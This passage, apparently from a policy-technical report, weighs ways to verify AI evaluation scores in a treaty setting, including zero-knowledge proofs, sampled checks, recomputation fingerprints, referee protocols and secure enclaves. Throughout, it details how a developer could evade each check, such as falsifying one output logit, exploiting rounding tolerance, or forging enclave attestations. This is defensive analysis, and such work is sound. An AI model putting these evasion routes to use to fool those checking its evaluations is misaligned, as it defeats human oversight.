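The developer also has to run the whole test on the integer version of the model and write a prover for the model's architecture, even if the prover is used only once. Sampling doesn't reduce the memory each proof needs either. It could greatly reduce the computation needed to prove the million-token agent tasks, but only after somebody has built a prover that can handle a single text of that length.

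### One success among thousands of attempts

Some evaluations depend on whether the model ever succeeds. For example, an agreement might require a halt if a model breaks into a protected test network even once in 2,000 attempts. If it succeeds once, the developer can hide this by falsifying a single record. A sample of 59 attempts has about a 3 per cent chance of including that record, and a sample of 299 has about a 15 per cent chance. A 95 per cent chance of including it requires proving 1,900 attempts.

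*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) derives the same limit for checks on quantised models. An inspector can check that a developer rounded the weights honestly by redoing the rounding for a random sample of small blocks. If m of the N blocks were altered, the sample size needed to find one is proportional to N/m. A model with 7 billion parameters has about 27 million blocks, so an inspector would have to redo nearly all of them to find a single altered one.

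One proof is enough to show that a model succeeded at least once, but showing that it never succeeded requires a proof of every attempt. Sampling therefore suits a threshold on an average score, but not a rule that a single success would trigger. The parties could instead set the threshold at, for example, 40 successes in 2,000 attempts, although this would let a model that rarely succeeds continue.

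Penalties can make up for a low chance of detection, within limits. Suppose a developer gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught, and the chance of detection is P. The developer then has an incentive to cheat when (1 − P)·G is greater than P·L. At 95 per cent detection, any penalty above a nineteenth of the gain removes the incentive. At 3 per cent, the penalty has to be more than 32 times the gain. A treaty is unlikely to impose a penalty that large on a state that believes it is about to win a race for a decisive technology.

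### "Predict, then prove" and later challenges

The "predict, then prove" routine of South and colleagues lets the developer wait for a random draw before proving anything, and generate the proofs on idle hardware. If the developer eventually proves every answer, the total work is the same as proving them right away.

South and colleagues note that a proof generated after the answer was given shows that the provider has a model with the right hash that can produce that answer, but not that this model produced it at the time. The difference matters to a customer who wants to know which model served a request last month. It hardly matters for an evaluation with fixed random numbers, because the claim is about which answers the committed weights give.

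If proofs are delayed, the evaluation score remains an unproven claim until the last required proof arrives. A developer that resumes training before then may have a more capable model by the time a proof fails. The agreement would have to keep training paused until all required proofs arrive and set a deadline after which missing proofs count as failures.

South and colleagues also propose that customers challenge individual answers, either at random or when one looks suspicious. Each successful challenge guarantees only the challenged answer. Random challenges give the probabilities calculated above, while challenges based on suspicion can target the answers where cheating is most likely. In a capability test, inspectors might challenge wrong answers to questions that similar models get right. But a careful developer would falsify answers only where a failure would look normal, so some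 challenges should always be random.

South and colleagues suggest charging the challenger for the extra proofs and paying a reward of c/p if a proof fails, where c is the cost of one proof and p is the probability of an audit. The reward covers the challenger's costs only if at least a share p of the answers is false. If customers audit one answer in ten and the provider falsifies one in a hundred, the reward is 10c, but finding a false answer costs 100c on average. In a treaty, it would be simpler to make the developer pay for a fixed number of proofs.

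### Proving some layers of an answer

A developer can also prove only part of the calculation behind a single answer. *NanoZK* describes a system that builds a separate proof for each layer. Each proof refers to separate commitments to the layer's inputs and outputs, and the verifier checks that each layer's output commitment matches the next layer's input commitment. Several machines can then build proofs in parallel, and each needs only enough memory for one layer.

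The measured times come from one Intel Xeon processor with 64 GB of memory and exclude setup. The figures for a model as wide as GPT-2 are projections for GPUs.

| Part of the model | Width d | Proving time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in one layer | 16 | 0.9 s | measured |
| Attention in one layer | 256 | 184 s | measured |
| The rest of one layer | 64 to 768 | about 6.3 s | measured |
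| One complete layer | 128 | 94 s | measured |
| One complete layer | 768 | about 68 s | projected |
| All 12 layers of GPT-2 in turn | 768 | about 14 min | projected |
| All 12 layers on 12 GPUs | 768 | about 2 min | projected |

A complete layer with a width of 256 didn't fit in the machine's memory. The projection for a width of 768 looks optimistic. It is based on proving time growing with the square of the width and on GPUs being 15 to 30 times faster than the processor. At that rate, attention would take nine times as long as at a width of 256, or about 1,660 seconds on the processor and 55 to 110 seconds on a GPU, but the projection allows only about 25 seconds.

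Setup again limits how much time a developer saves by leaving layers out of the proof. For attention with a width of 256, setup takes 1,018 seconds, but the prover can reuse it for layers of the same shape. Including setup, proving attention in all 12 layers of such a model would take about 3,230 seconds, while proving it in one layer would take about 1,200, more than a third as long.

*NanoZK* states that full soundness requires verifying every layer. A developer could run the first 11 layers of a 12-layer model correctly and then replace the output of the last one with numbers that favour a wrong answer. The first 11 layers would all pass verification, so a verifier that checked six layers at random would catch the change only half the time.

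*NanoZK* suggests that an auditor with a limited budget verify the layers with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's predictions react to small changes in its weights. On GPT-2, the top half of the layers accounted for 64.7 per cent of the sensitivity, compared with 54.3 per cent for a random half. The paper presents this as a way to save effort, not a security guarantee, because it works only if the provider can't predict the choice or the auditor accepts a chance of missing a falsified layer. In an evaluation, the developer has the weights and can calculate the ranking itself, so if it wanted to cheat, it would falsify one of the other layers.

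Random selection avoids that problem but needs many proofs. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) divides the calculation into chunks and proves a few of them, including three chosen at random from 161. If one of the 161 is false, the random sample has a 3/161 (1.86 per cent) chance of including it. A stronger proof of each chunk would not improve this chance, because the sample usually leaves out the false one.

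Sampling unencoded chunks can miss a single error because the error stays in one chunk. Complete proofs avoid this weakness because their polynomial encoding spreads the error's effect.

Spreading the sample over many answers doesn't improve detection either, for the same amount of work. Suppose 50 of 5,000 answers are false and each contains one false chunk. Proving three random chunks of every answer takes 15,000 chunk proofs and gives about a 61 per cent chance of catching the developer. Proving every chunk of 93 answers takes about the same number of proofs and gives the same chance. Chunks are still useful for fitting a proof into memory.

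Checking only some of the values in each sampled layer makes errors even less likely to be caught. *TensorCommitments* (2026) gives a lower bound of p·(1 − (1 − ρ)^k) on the chance of catching an error in a given layer, where p is the chance of picking that layer, ρ is the share of its values that are wrong, and k is the number of values checked. The bound is 9.5 per cent when p = 10 per cent, ρ = 1 per cent and k = 300. Checking more values cannot raise it above 10 per cent, because that is the chance of picking the layer at all.

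### Random paths through the calculation

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues replace complete proofs with random checks in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*. The prover runs the model, commits to the weights and to every number the layers calculate, and then reveals a few of them. The verifier picks a random output number and checks the arithmetic using all the numbers and weights that feed into it. It then picks one of those input numbers at random and repeats the check one layer back, continuing until it reaches the prompt.

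For Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, committing to the calculation took 5.8 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, and verification took 12.44 milliseconds. When zkLLM was rerun on the same machine, building its proof took 388.3 seconds. The new method's proof is larger than zkLLM's, at about 3.4 MB. For 5,000 answers of the size tested, the commitments would take 29 seconds and the proofs would take up 17 GB.

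This speed depends on an assumption that Anchuri and colleagues call separability. They assume that if two models give clearly different outputs for the same prompt, the numbers inside the models also differ in many places. A provider that secretly ran another model would then have to reveal numbers that don't fit the committed weights. To get the total error, their theorem adds the chance that the internal numbers don't differ enough to the chance that a random path misses the difference.

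They tested the assumption on two pairs of models:

- Two versions of the image classifier ResNet-18, one trained to tell dogs from cats and the other dogs from squirrels. On 3,522 pictures of dogs, with 50 random paths each, the average difference along a path was never below 0.070.
- The base version of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and the version trained for chat. On 25 texts, the smallest difference was about 0.013, in the first block of layers, and the largest average was 0.267, in the last.

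The researchers also tried to forge the internal numbers. They started from a desired output and used gradient descent, the usual method for training models, to search for numbers that would fit the Llama weights. They measured about 3.5 million paths, and the difference never fell below 0.373.

These results are weaker evidence than they look because Anchuri and colleagues didn't measure the difference that the verifier checks. They applied the right weights to both models' internal numbers and compared the results. The verifier can only check whether the numbers the prover revealed are consistent with each other, because it never sees the right model's numbers. If a prover changes one number in an early layer and calculates everything after it with the right weights, every later layer can differ greatly from the honest run and still pass its check.

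The simplest way for a developer to lower a model's score on a multiple-choice question is to run the real model honestly, then raise the final output number for one wrong token above the number for the right one. In Llama 2, this makes only one of the 32,000 output numbers false. A random path has a 1 in 32,000 chance of starting at that number, so the verifier would need about 96,000 paths to catch the change with 95 per cent probability.

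Anchuri and colleagues acknowledge that, in a layer of N numbers, checking a single path has at most a 1/N chance of finding one altered number. They leave protection against arbitrary cheating on language models as an open problem, and recommend the method for auditing services that answer many queries or whose providers face heavy penalties. The method may catch a company that routinely serves a cheaper model, but it is a poor fit for a treaty, where the developer has one test to pass and a strong incentive to prepare for it.

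The method also gives up secrecy, because the verifier can read the opened weights and activations (the numbers a layer passes on). One path reveals up to about 800,000 weights. If every answer in a 5,000-prompt test had its own path, the verifier could collect roughly 40 per cent of a 7-billion-parameter model. Anchuri and colleagues suggest using a zero-knowledge proof to show that the numbers on the path are consistent without revealing them. This should take much less work than proving the whole calculation, but they haven't built it, and it wouldn't improve the chance of finding a small change.

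### Sampling floating-point arithmetic in training

*A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) describes two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that prove randomly chosen stages of a training run. A more ambitious design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is relevant to evaluations because it checks the 16-bit arithmetic that GPUs perform, so the developer wouldn't have to convert the model to integers.

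The developer first commits to the training data, the starting weights and a private description of the training procedure. During training, its GPUs hash six tables of numbers in every layer at every step. Devices on the cables between servers hash the data passing through, which gives the auditor a record that the developer didn't produce. The auditor later picks a step, a table and random entries. The developer repeats that step from stored weights, and a zero-knowledge virtual machine checks that the chosen entries match the hashes and the arithmetic.

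For each checked entry, the virtual machine must prove a full row-by-column calculation, including every rounding. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose checking 4,605 entries per table. If at least 1 per cent of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4,605, or about 10^−20. With this sampling, proving one training step for Llama 3.1 405B takes about 2.6 × 10^13 constraints instead of 5.5 × 10^18.

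The estimated overhead of 2 to 10 per cent comes to $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million training run. Most of this pays for making the GPUs give identical results every time. Hashing accounts for an estimated 0.5 to 1.5 per cent. The proposed proofs cover 10,000 small checks, 600 medium-sized ones and ten complete training steps, and would cost about $326,000 in total. That estimate assumes that a GPU can handle a million constraints per second and that each multiplication and addition takes about 90 constraints, but nobody has measured either figure for this design.

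If the run had 100,000 steps, the ten complete checks would cover one step in 10,000. A developer that swapped in different weights once would create only one false transition between steps, and those checks would almost certainly miss it. The smaller checks add some chance of finding it, but they cover only a few of the tables in any step.

The entry samples have the same weakness on a smaller scale. For a text of 2,048 tokens, one layer of Llama 3.1 405B produces a table of about 34 million numbers. A sample of 4,605 would have about a 0.014 per cent chance of finding a single altered number. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list as an open problem how to find the smallest change that a rational cheat could exploit.

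For an evaluation, this method could also cost more than a complete integer proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that checking one layer's forward pass costs about $60, so checking all 126 layers for a 2,048-token text would cost about $7,600. At the research speed used earlier, a complete integer proof of the same text would cost about $20. An auditor could reduce the difference by drawing one sample from a large batch of texts, but would be even less likely to notice a change in any one answer.

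Much of the system doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list 13 open problems and consider three of them critical:

- Attention has to run reproducibly at lower cost. The backward part of the calculation, which training needs but an evaluation doesn't, currently takes 23 to 82 per cent longer in reproducible mode.
- The auditor needs a reliable way to match the data on the cables to the numbers in the model. The format of that data depends on Nvidia's communication software and its settings.
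- Nobody has produced a zero-knowledge proof of the backward calculation for a full language model in floating-point arithmetic. They call this the riskiest step and say that a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, although many frontier models depend on both. An evaluation doesn't need the backward calculation or the record of a long training run, so a version for evaluations could be easier to build, though it would still need the virtual machine and reproducible GPU arithmetic.

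### What each shortcut gives up

In the table, a "prepared cheat" is a developer that knows the checking method and designs its false result to pass it. "Finality" is the point at which both sides can treat the score as settled.

| Scheme | Detection of small changes | Secrecy of the model | Protection against a prepared cheat | Finality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of complete answers | poor if a few false answers decide the result | kept | kept, if the draw follows the commitment | after the sampled proofs |
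| Score from the proved sample alone | no unproved answers count, but the margin is about 5 points with 400 proofs | kept | kept, if the draw follows the commitment | after the sampled proofs |
| "Predict, then prove" for every answer (South and colleagues) | kept | kept | kept | delayed until the last proof |
| Challenges to single answers (South and colleagues) | none for answers that nobody challenges | kept | weak if the developer can guess the challenges | open until the challenge period ends |
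| Selected layers (*NanoZK*) | none in the other layers | kept | lost if the developer can predict the selection | after the selected proofs |
| Random paths (Anchuri and colleagues) | at most 1/N for one altered number in a layer of N | lost, because each path reveals weights | not established for language models | within seconds, if the verifier is online |
| Sampled floating-point entries (Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues) | poor if far fewer than 1 per cent of entries change | kept by design | depends on network devices that don't exist yet | after the challenges, which need stored weights or a repeat of the run |

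## Recomputation and secure hardware as cheaper substitutes

Zero-knowledge proofs take so much computing because the verifier must not see the weights and trusts nobody who has seen them. If the verifier trusts an inspector who can see the weights, or a chip that keeps them secret, checking a score takes little more computing than running the test.

### Running the model again

An inspector who holds the weights can repeat the developer's calculation. As with a proof, a single pass over the finished text is enough. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) reports that this pass is three to five times as fast as generating text.

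Recomputation is difficult to use as a check because two honest runs rarely match exactly. The order of floating-point additions varies with the software, the number of requests and the chip, since each type of GPU splits a long sum among its cores differently. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a model with 235 billion parameters gave 80 different answers across 1,000 runs of the same prompt, even though it always picked the most probable token.

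*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by comparing only the largest intermediate values. Rounding does the most damage to small values, which often remain after two large numbers nearly cancel out. Every 32 tokens, the developer's software records the 128 largest values in the model's last layer and packs them into a 258-byte fingerprint. The inspector recalculates the values and rejects the fingerprint if more than 38 have the wrong exponent (the part of a floating-point number that gives its rough size), or if the remaining digits are too far off on average.

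In honest runs on different GPUs and software, at most 28 exponents differed. When the researchers added a hidden instruction to praise tacos, at least 67 differed. The method made no errors in these tests, but the researchers expect small changes to a prompt or slight extra training to be harder to detect. For Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters, recording the fingerprints took 0.26 milliseconds per token and a check took 81 milliseconds. The fingerprints for 5 million tokens would take up about 40 MB.

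People already use the method. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a model trained partly on text that untrusted computers generated. Validators check the fingerprints up to 100 times faster than those computers produce the text, and can save more time by checking only a random sample.

Ong and colleagues exaggerate the advantage over zero-knowledge proofs. They estimate that zkLLM would take 23 days to prove a 2,000-token answer and that the verifier would take another 18 days to check the proof. Karvonen and colleagues repeat the two figures but describe them as commitment and proving times. Both papers multiply zkLLM's times by 2,000. But zkLLM commits to the weights only once, and its 803-second proof covers 2,048 tokens, so commitment and proof together take about half an hour.

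A more serious problem for a treaty is that TOPLOC checks whether the model's activations match the text, not whether the model wrote it. A developer could write a wrong answer by hand, run the real model on it and record fingerprints that pass the check.

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by checking the choice of each token. Common software picks a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. If the developer and the inspector use the same random seed, the inspector can repeat the choice. Suppose the totals are 20.3 for answer A and 16.1 for answer B, but the developer reports B. Rounding normally reverses only near-ties, so a difference of 4.2 is strong evidence that the report is false.

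More than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly in the tests. Averaging the gaps over 300 tokens was enough to detect a model with weights rounded to 4 bits, with almost no errors at a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B on a mixture of GPU types, the average failed to reveal a fault that replaced 1 per cent of tokens with a random choice between the two most likely tokens, but methods that gave more weight to rare, large gaps detected it.

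A dishonest developer could still exploit the tolerance for rounding. If 2 per cent of tokens may differ, the developer can choose between near-ties at about eight places in a 400-token answer. Two options at each place give 256 versions of the answer, some of which may be wrong. Running the test on an integer version of the model would prevent this, because the inspector could then require an exact match.

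An inspector with enough GPUs could also run the whole test instead of checking the developer's answers. Fingerprints and token checks are most useful to an inspector who has little hardware and checks a sample. Either way, the inspector has to hold the weights, and the rival state has to trust the inspector.

### Two operators and a referee

Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, reduce the trust needed to one honest party out of two. Two operators run the same model on the same input, and a referee with little computing power settles any disagreement:

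1. Each operator sends a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the referee accepts the result.
2. If they differ, each operator sends hashes of the inputs and outputs of every operation in the model, in order.
3. The referee finds the first operation where the two lists differ.
4. If the operators agree on the inputs to that operation but not on its output, the referee recomputes it and rejects the operator that got it wrong.

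The referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources that running the model takes.

This works only if honest operators get identical results down to the last bit. Arun and colleagues wrote a library that lets a GPU calculate the entries of a matrix product in any order but fixes the order in which it adds up the products within each entry. On an A100, inference took 58 per cent longer with the library for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 98 per cent longer for one with 8 billion. The library supports only 32-bit numbers and a single GPU, whereas frontier models run on many GPUs with 16 bits or fewer. An A100's peak speed with 32-bit numbers is a sixteenth of its 16-bit peak, so the slowdown compared with normal 16-bit inference could be much larger.

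Arun and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Gensyn, justify the method by comparing it with cryptographic proofs that have an overhead ratio of at least 10,000 relative to running the model. FlashProve's ratio is 72 to 94, which makes the method's advantage much smaller.

A rival state that acted as one of the operators would have to trust only itself, but it would also have the weights. The developer could instead give the weights to two contractors, but if both reported the same false result, the referee would never investigate it.

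### Hidden checks in encrypted prompts

Private inference protects the prompt instead of the model. The user encrypts the prompt, and the provider runs the model on it without being able to read it. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Arka Pal and colleagues use this secrecy to check the provider's work.

The user hides three extra tokens at random places in the prompt and sets the model's attention so that the extra tokens don't affect the others. The provider returns the model's scores for the next token at every position. The user compares the scores at the three hidden positions with a table that a trusted party prepared using the right model. The provider can't tell which positions the user will check. Honest runs differed by at most 10.9 in total across all the scores, while one extra training step changed the scores by at least 471.

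A provider could still skip some of the work. If it skips one random token of a 131-token prompt, it has a 98 per cent chance of avoiding the three hidden ones and passing. A second version of the protocol therefore adds one of 100 secret noise patterns to the prompt's tokens, and a small predictor has to recognise the pattern in the output at each position. A provider that skips a token has at most a 1 per cent chance of guessing the pattern. But the predictor is only about 99 per cent accurate. If its errors were independent, requiring all 128 predictions to be right would reject 72 per cent of honest answers.

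The second version took 22.1 seconds to produce one token with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on an A100, while zkLLM took 369.7 seconds to prove one. For 100 tokens, the times were 2,260 and 35,860 seconds. But Pal and colleagues count a separate zkLLM proof for each token. Sun and colleagues proved 2,048 tokens at once with the same model in 620 seconds, so zkLLM should be faster than the second version for answers longer than about 30 tokens.

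The protocol also assumes that the weights are public, and the encryption scheme used in the test relies on two computing parties not sharing information with each other. The protocol hides the questions from the provider, which an ordinary proof cannot do, so a developer can't recognize a question about pathogens and deliberately answer it wrong.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that isolates a calculation from the owner of the machine. It encrypts the data in main memory and on the links between chips. It also signs an attestation, which is a statement of which software it loaded. Anyone can check this signature against the chip maker's public key before sending secrets to the machine.

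In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) ran AI evaluations in a secure enclave. The developer sends the encrypted weights to the enclave, and the auditor sends the encrypted test and scoring program. The enclave runs the test and publishes a signed statement that links hashes of the model, the program and the questions to the score. A zero-knowledge proof would establish essentially the same claim. The enclave keeps the weights secret from the auditor and the questions secret from the developer.

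The prototype ran an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with weights rounded to 4 bits, in Amazon's enclaves, which had no GPU. On 500 prompts from each of three tests, it handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the 16-bit model on an ordinary GPU. It scored 51.4 per cent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 58.9 per cent on the GPU. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the GPU, a ratio of 48. Schnabl and colleagues give the ratio to GPU inference as 21.7, but that figure is for the same kind of processor without an enclave.

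Newer GPUs have their own enclaves, which avoid most of the slowdown. The table gives the remaining slowdown relative to the same GPU outside enclave mode.

| Source | GPUs and model | Conditions | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Hopper, several models | most typical requests | below 7% |
| Verma and Drean | one H200 (Hopper), Llama 3.3 70B | single GPU | 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | four B200s (Blackwell), MiniMax-M2.7 | tuned software, long answers | 1.5% |
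| Verma and Drean | eight B300s (Blackwell), Kimi K2.6 | standard vLLM, 128 requests at once | 32% |
| Verma and Drean | eight B300s (Blackwell), Kimi K2.6 | standard vLLM, one request | 54% |

The results vary so much because the GPU's own arithmetic runs at full speed, and only communication with other chips becomes slower. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) found that sending one command to the GPU took 15.7 microseconds in enclave mode and 3.45 without it. In a test of a simplified model, each token step needed about 181 commands, and sending them one at a time made the step 2.4 times slower. Recording them once and replaying them as a single command cut the slowdown to 4 per cent. Large batches also help because each command does more work, so an evaluation with thousands of prompts should have a slowdown near the low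 end of the range.

The people who measured these slowdowns have a commercial interest in low figures. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai. Verma and Drean wrote *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (2026) for Tinfoil, which runs all its models in enclaves. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024) was written by a team that includes several researchers at Phala Network, which also sells enclave computing. However, Verma and Drean also published unfavourable results.

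*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, University of Murcia and IBM, 2025) reports 45 to 70 per cent higher throughput without enclave mode. The test repeatedly swapped models in and out of GPU memory, whereas an evaluation can load its model once.

### Attacks with a screwdriver

These speed tests do not show that an enclave is secure. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed *TEE.fail*, an attack on the enclaves in Intel and AMD processors. The attacker places a device between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. According to The Hacker News (2025), the equipment costs less than $1,000, and the attack can extract the secret keys that sign attestations, even from fully updated machines. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker can use these keys to defeat Nvidia's GPU enclaves too.

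The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* says that the attack takes about 15 minutes. The researchers forged an attestation with nonsensical contents, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its enclaves will prevent physical attacks on the memory connection, and neither plans a fix. Four months earlier, Schnabl and colleagues had relied on memory encryption to stop physical attackers.

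A cloud customer may accept this risk because an attacker would have to get into the data centre. In a treaty, the developer normally owns the machine and can open it at any time. With a stolen key, the developer could sign any score without running the test. If the rival state kept the machine instead, it could try to steal the weights with the same kind of attack. The two states could guard the machine together, but trust in the result would then depend on seals, cameras and guards as well as on the chip.

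Secure hardware also requires trust in the chip maker. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are all American companies, and China might suspect that one of them would sign a false attestation if the US government asked. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating the audit on enclaves from different makers, so that each side can choose which signature to trust. This makes it harder to fake a score, but it puts the weights at greater risk, because breaking any one enclave could leak them.

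### One evaluation, five ways

In the 5-million-token evaluation of Llama 3.1 405B, reading the text once costs about $8 of GPU time. Generating it could take three to five times as long, so the evaluation itself costs up to about $40. The table compares the additional costs of checking it.

| Method | Cost of the check | Cost per million tokens | Who sees the weights | Who must be trusted | Can a rival state check the result itself? |
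|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full zero-knowledge proof | $1,000 to $180,000 | $200 to $36,000 | only the developer | nobody, if the proof system is sound | yes |
| Recomputation | $8 | about $2 | the inspector | the inspector | only if it gets the weights |
| Two operators and a referee | $120 to $2,500 | $24 to $500 | both operators | either one of the operators | yes, as an operator with the weights |
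| Private inference with hidden checks | about $2.7 million | $540,000 | everyone | whoever prepares the table, and two parties that must not collude | only for a public model |
| Secure enclave | less than $30 | less than $6 | only the developer, unless someone breaks the enclave | the chip maker and everyone with access to the machine | it can check the signature, but not whether someone has stolen the key |

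The figures for the referee method assume that both operators take twice as long as usual. The higher figure also assumes that 32-bit arithmetic makes the operators 16 times slower. The private inference figure assumes that half the tokens are generated and that the cost grows in proportion to model size. Nobody has tested either method on a model this large.

For this evaluation, even the cheapest full proof costs at least 30 times as much as an enclave, but $1,000 is trivial in a dispute between states. The saving from using an enclave matters much more for the agent tasks, where a full proof could cost $16 million even at the company speed.

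### An enclave for the whole run and proofs for a sample

In a hybrid approach, the developer would run the whole evaluation inside an enclave, publish a commitment to all the answers, and then prove a random sample of them. If the developer reported a score of 59 per cent against a threshold of 60, it would need 290 proofs for a 95 per cent chance of detecting a concealed score that should have triggered a halt. At the costs in the table, those proofs would total between $60 and $10,500, plus up to about $50 for committing to the weights.

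The enclave would have to run the integer version of the model, since the proofs apply to that version. In Schnabl and colleagues' design, an enclave can also convert the original model and sign a statement that the integer version came from it. That would make it harder for a developer to choose a conversion that lowers the score.

An enclave can also run the parts of a test that are hardest to prove, such as a code interpreter, a simulated computer network or a judge model. It can keep the questions secret from the developer until the test is over, although proving a sample of the answers would then reveal the questions in that sample.

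In the hybrid, only the enclave protects the unsampled answers. A developer with a stolen key could falsify any of them, and the verifier would be no better off than with the sample alone. The sample would still give the stated 95 per cent for an average score, but a small sample gives almost no protection when a single success would trigger a rule.

The rival should assume that the enclave is already broken and choose a sample large enough to be convincing without it, because a state that owns the machine can buy the equipment to break the enclave for less than $1,000. Supporters could reply that a cheat must now escape the sample as well as break the enclave. A 10 per cent chance of breaking the enclave and a 5 per cent chance of escaping the sample would leave only a 0.5 per cent chance of successful cheating, but this calculation doesn't apply to a state with that access and equipment.

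If a compromised enclave signed an answer that the committed model could not have produced, the proof would fail. The verifier would then at least know that it could no longer trust that machine's signatures, including those on the parts of the test that nobody can prove.
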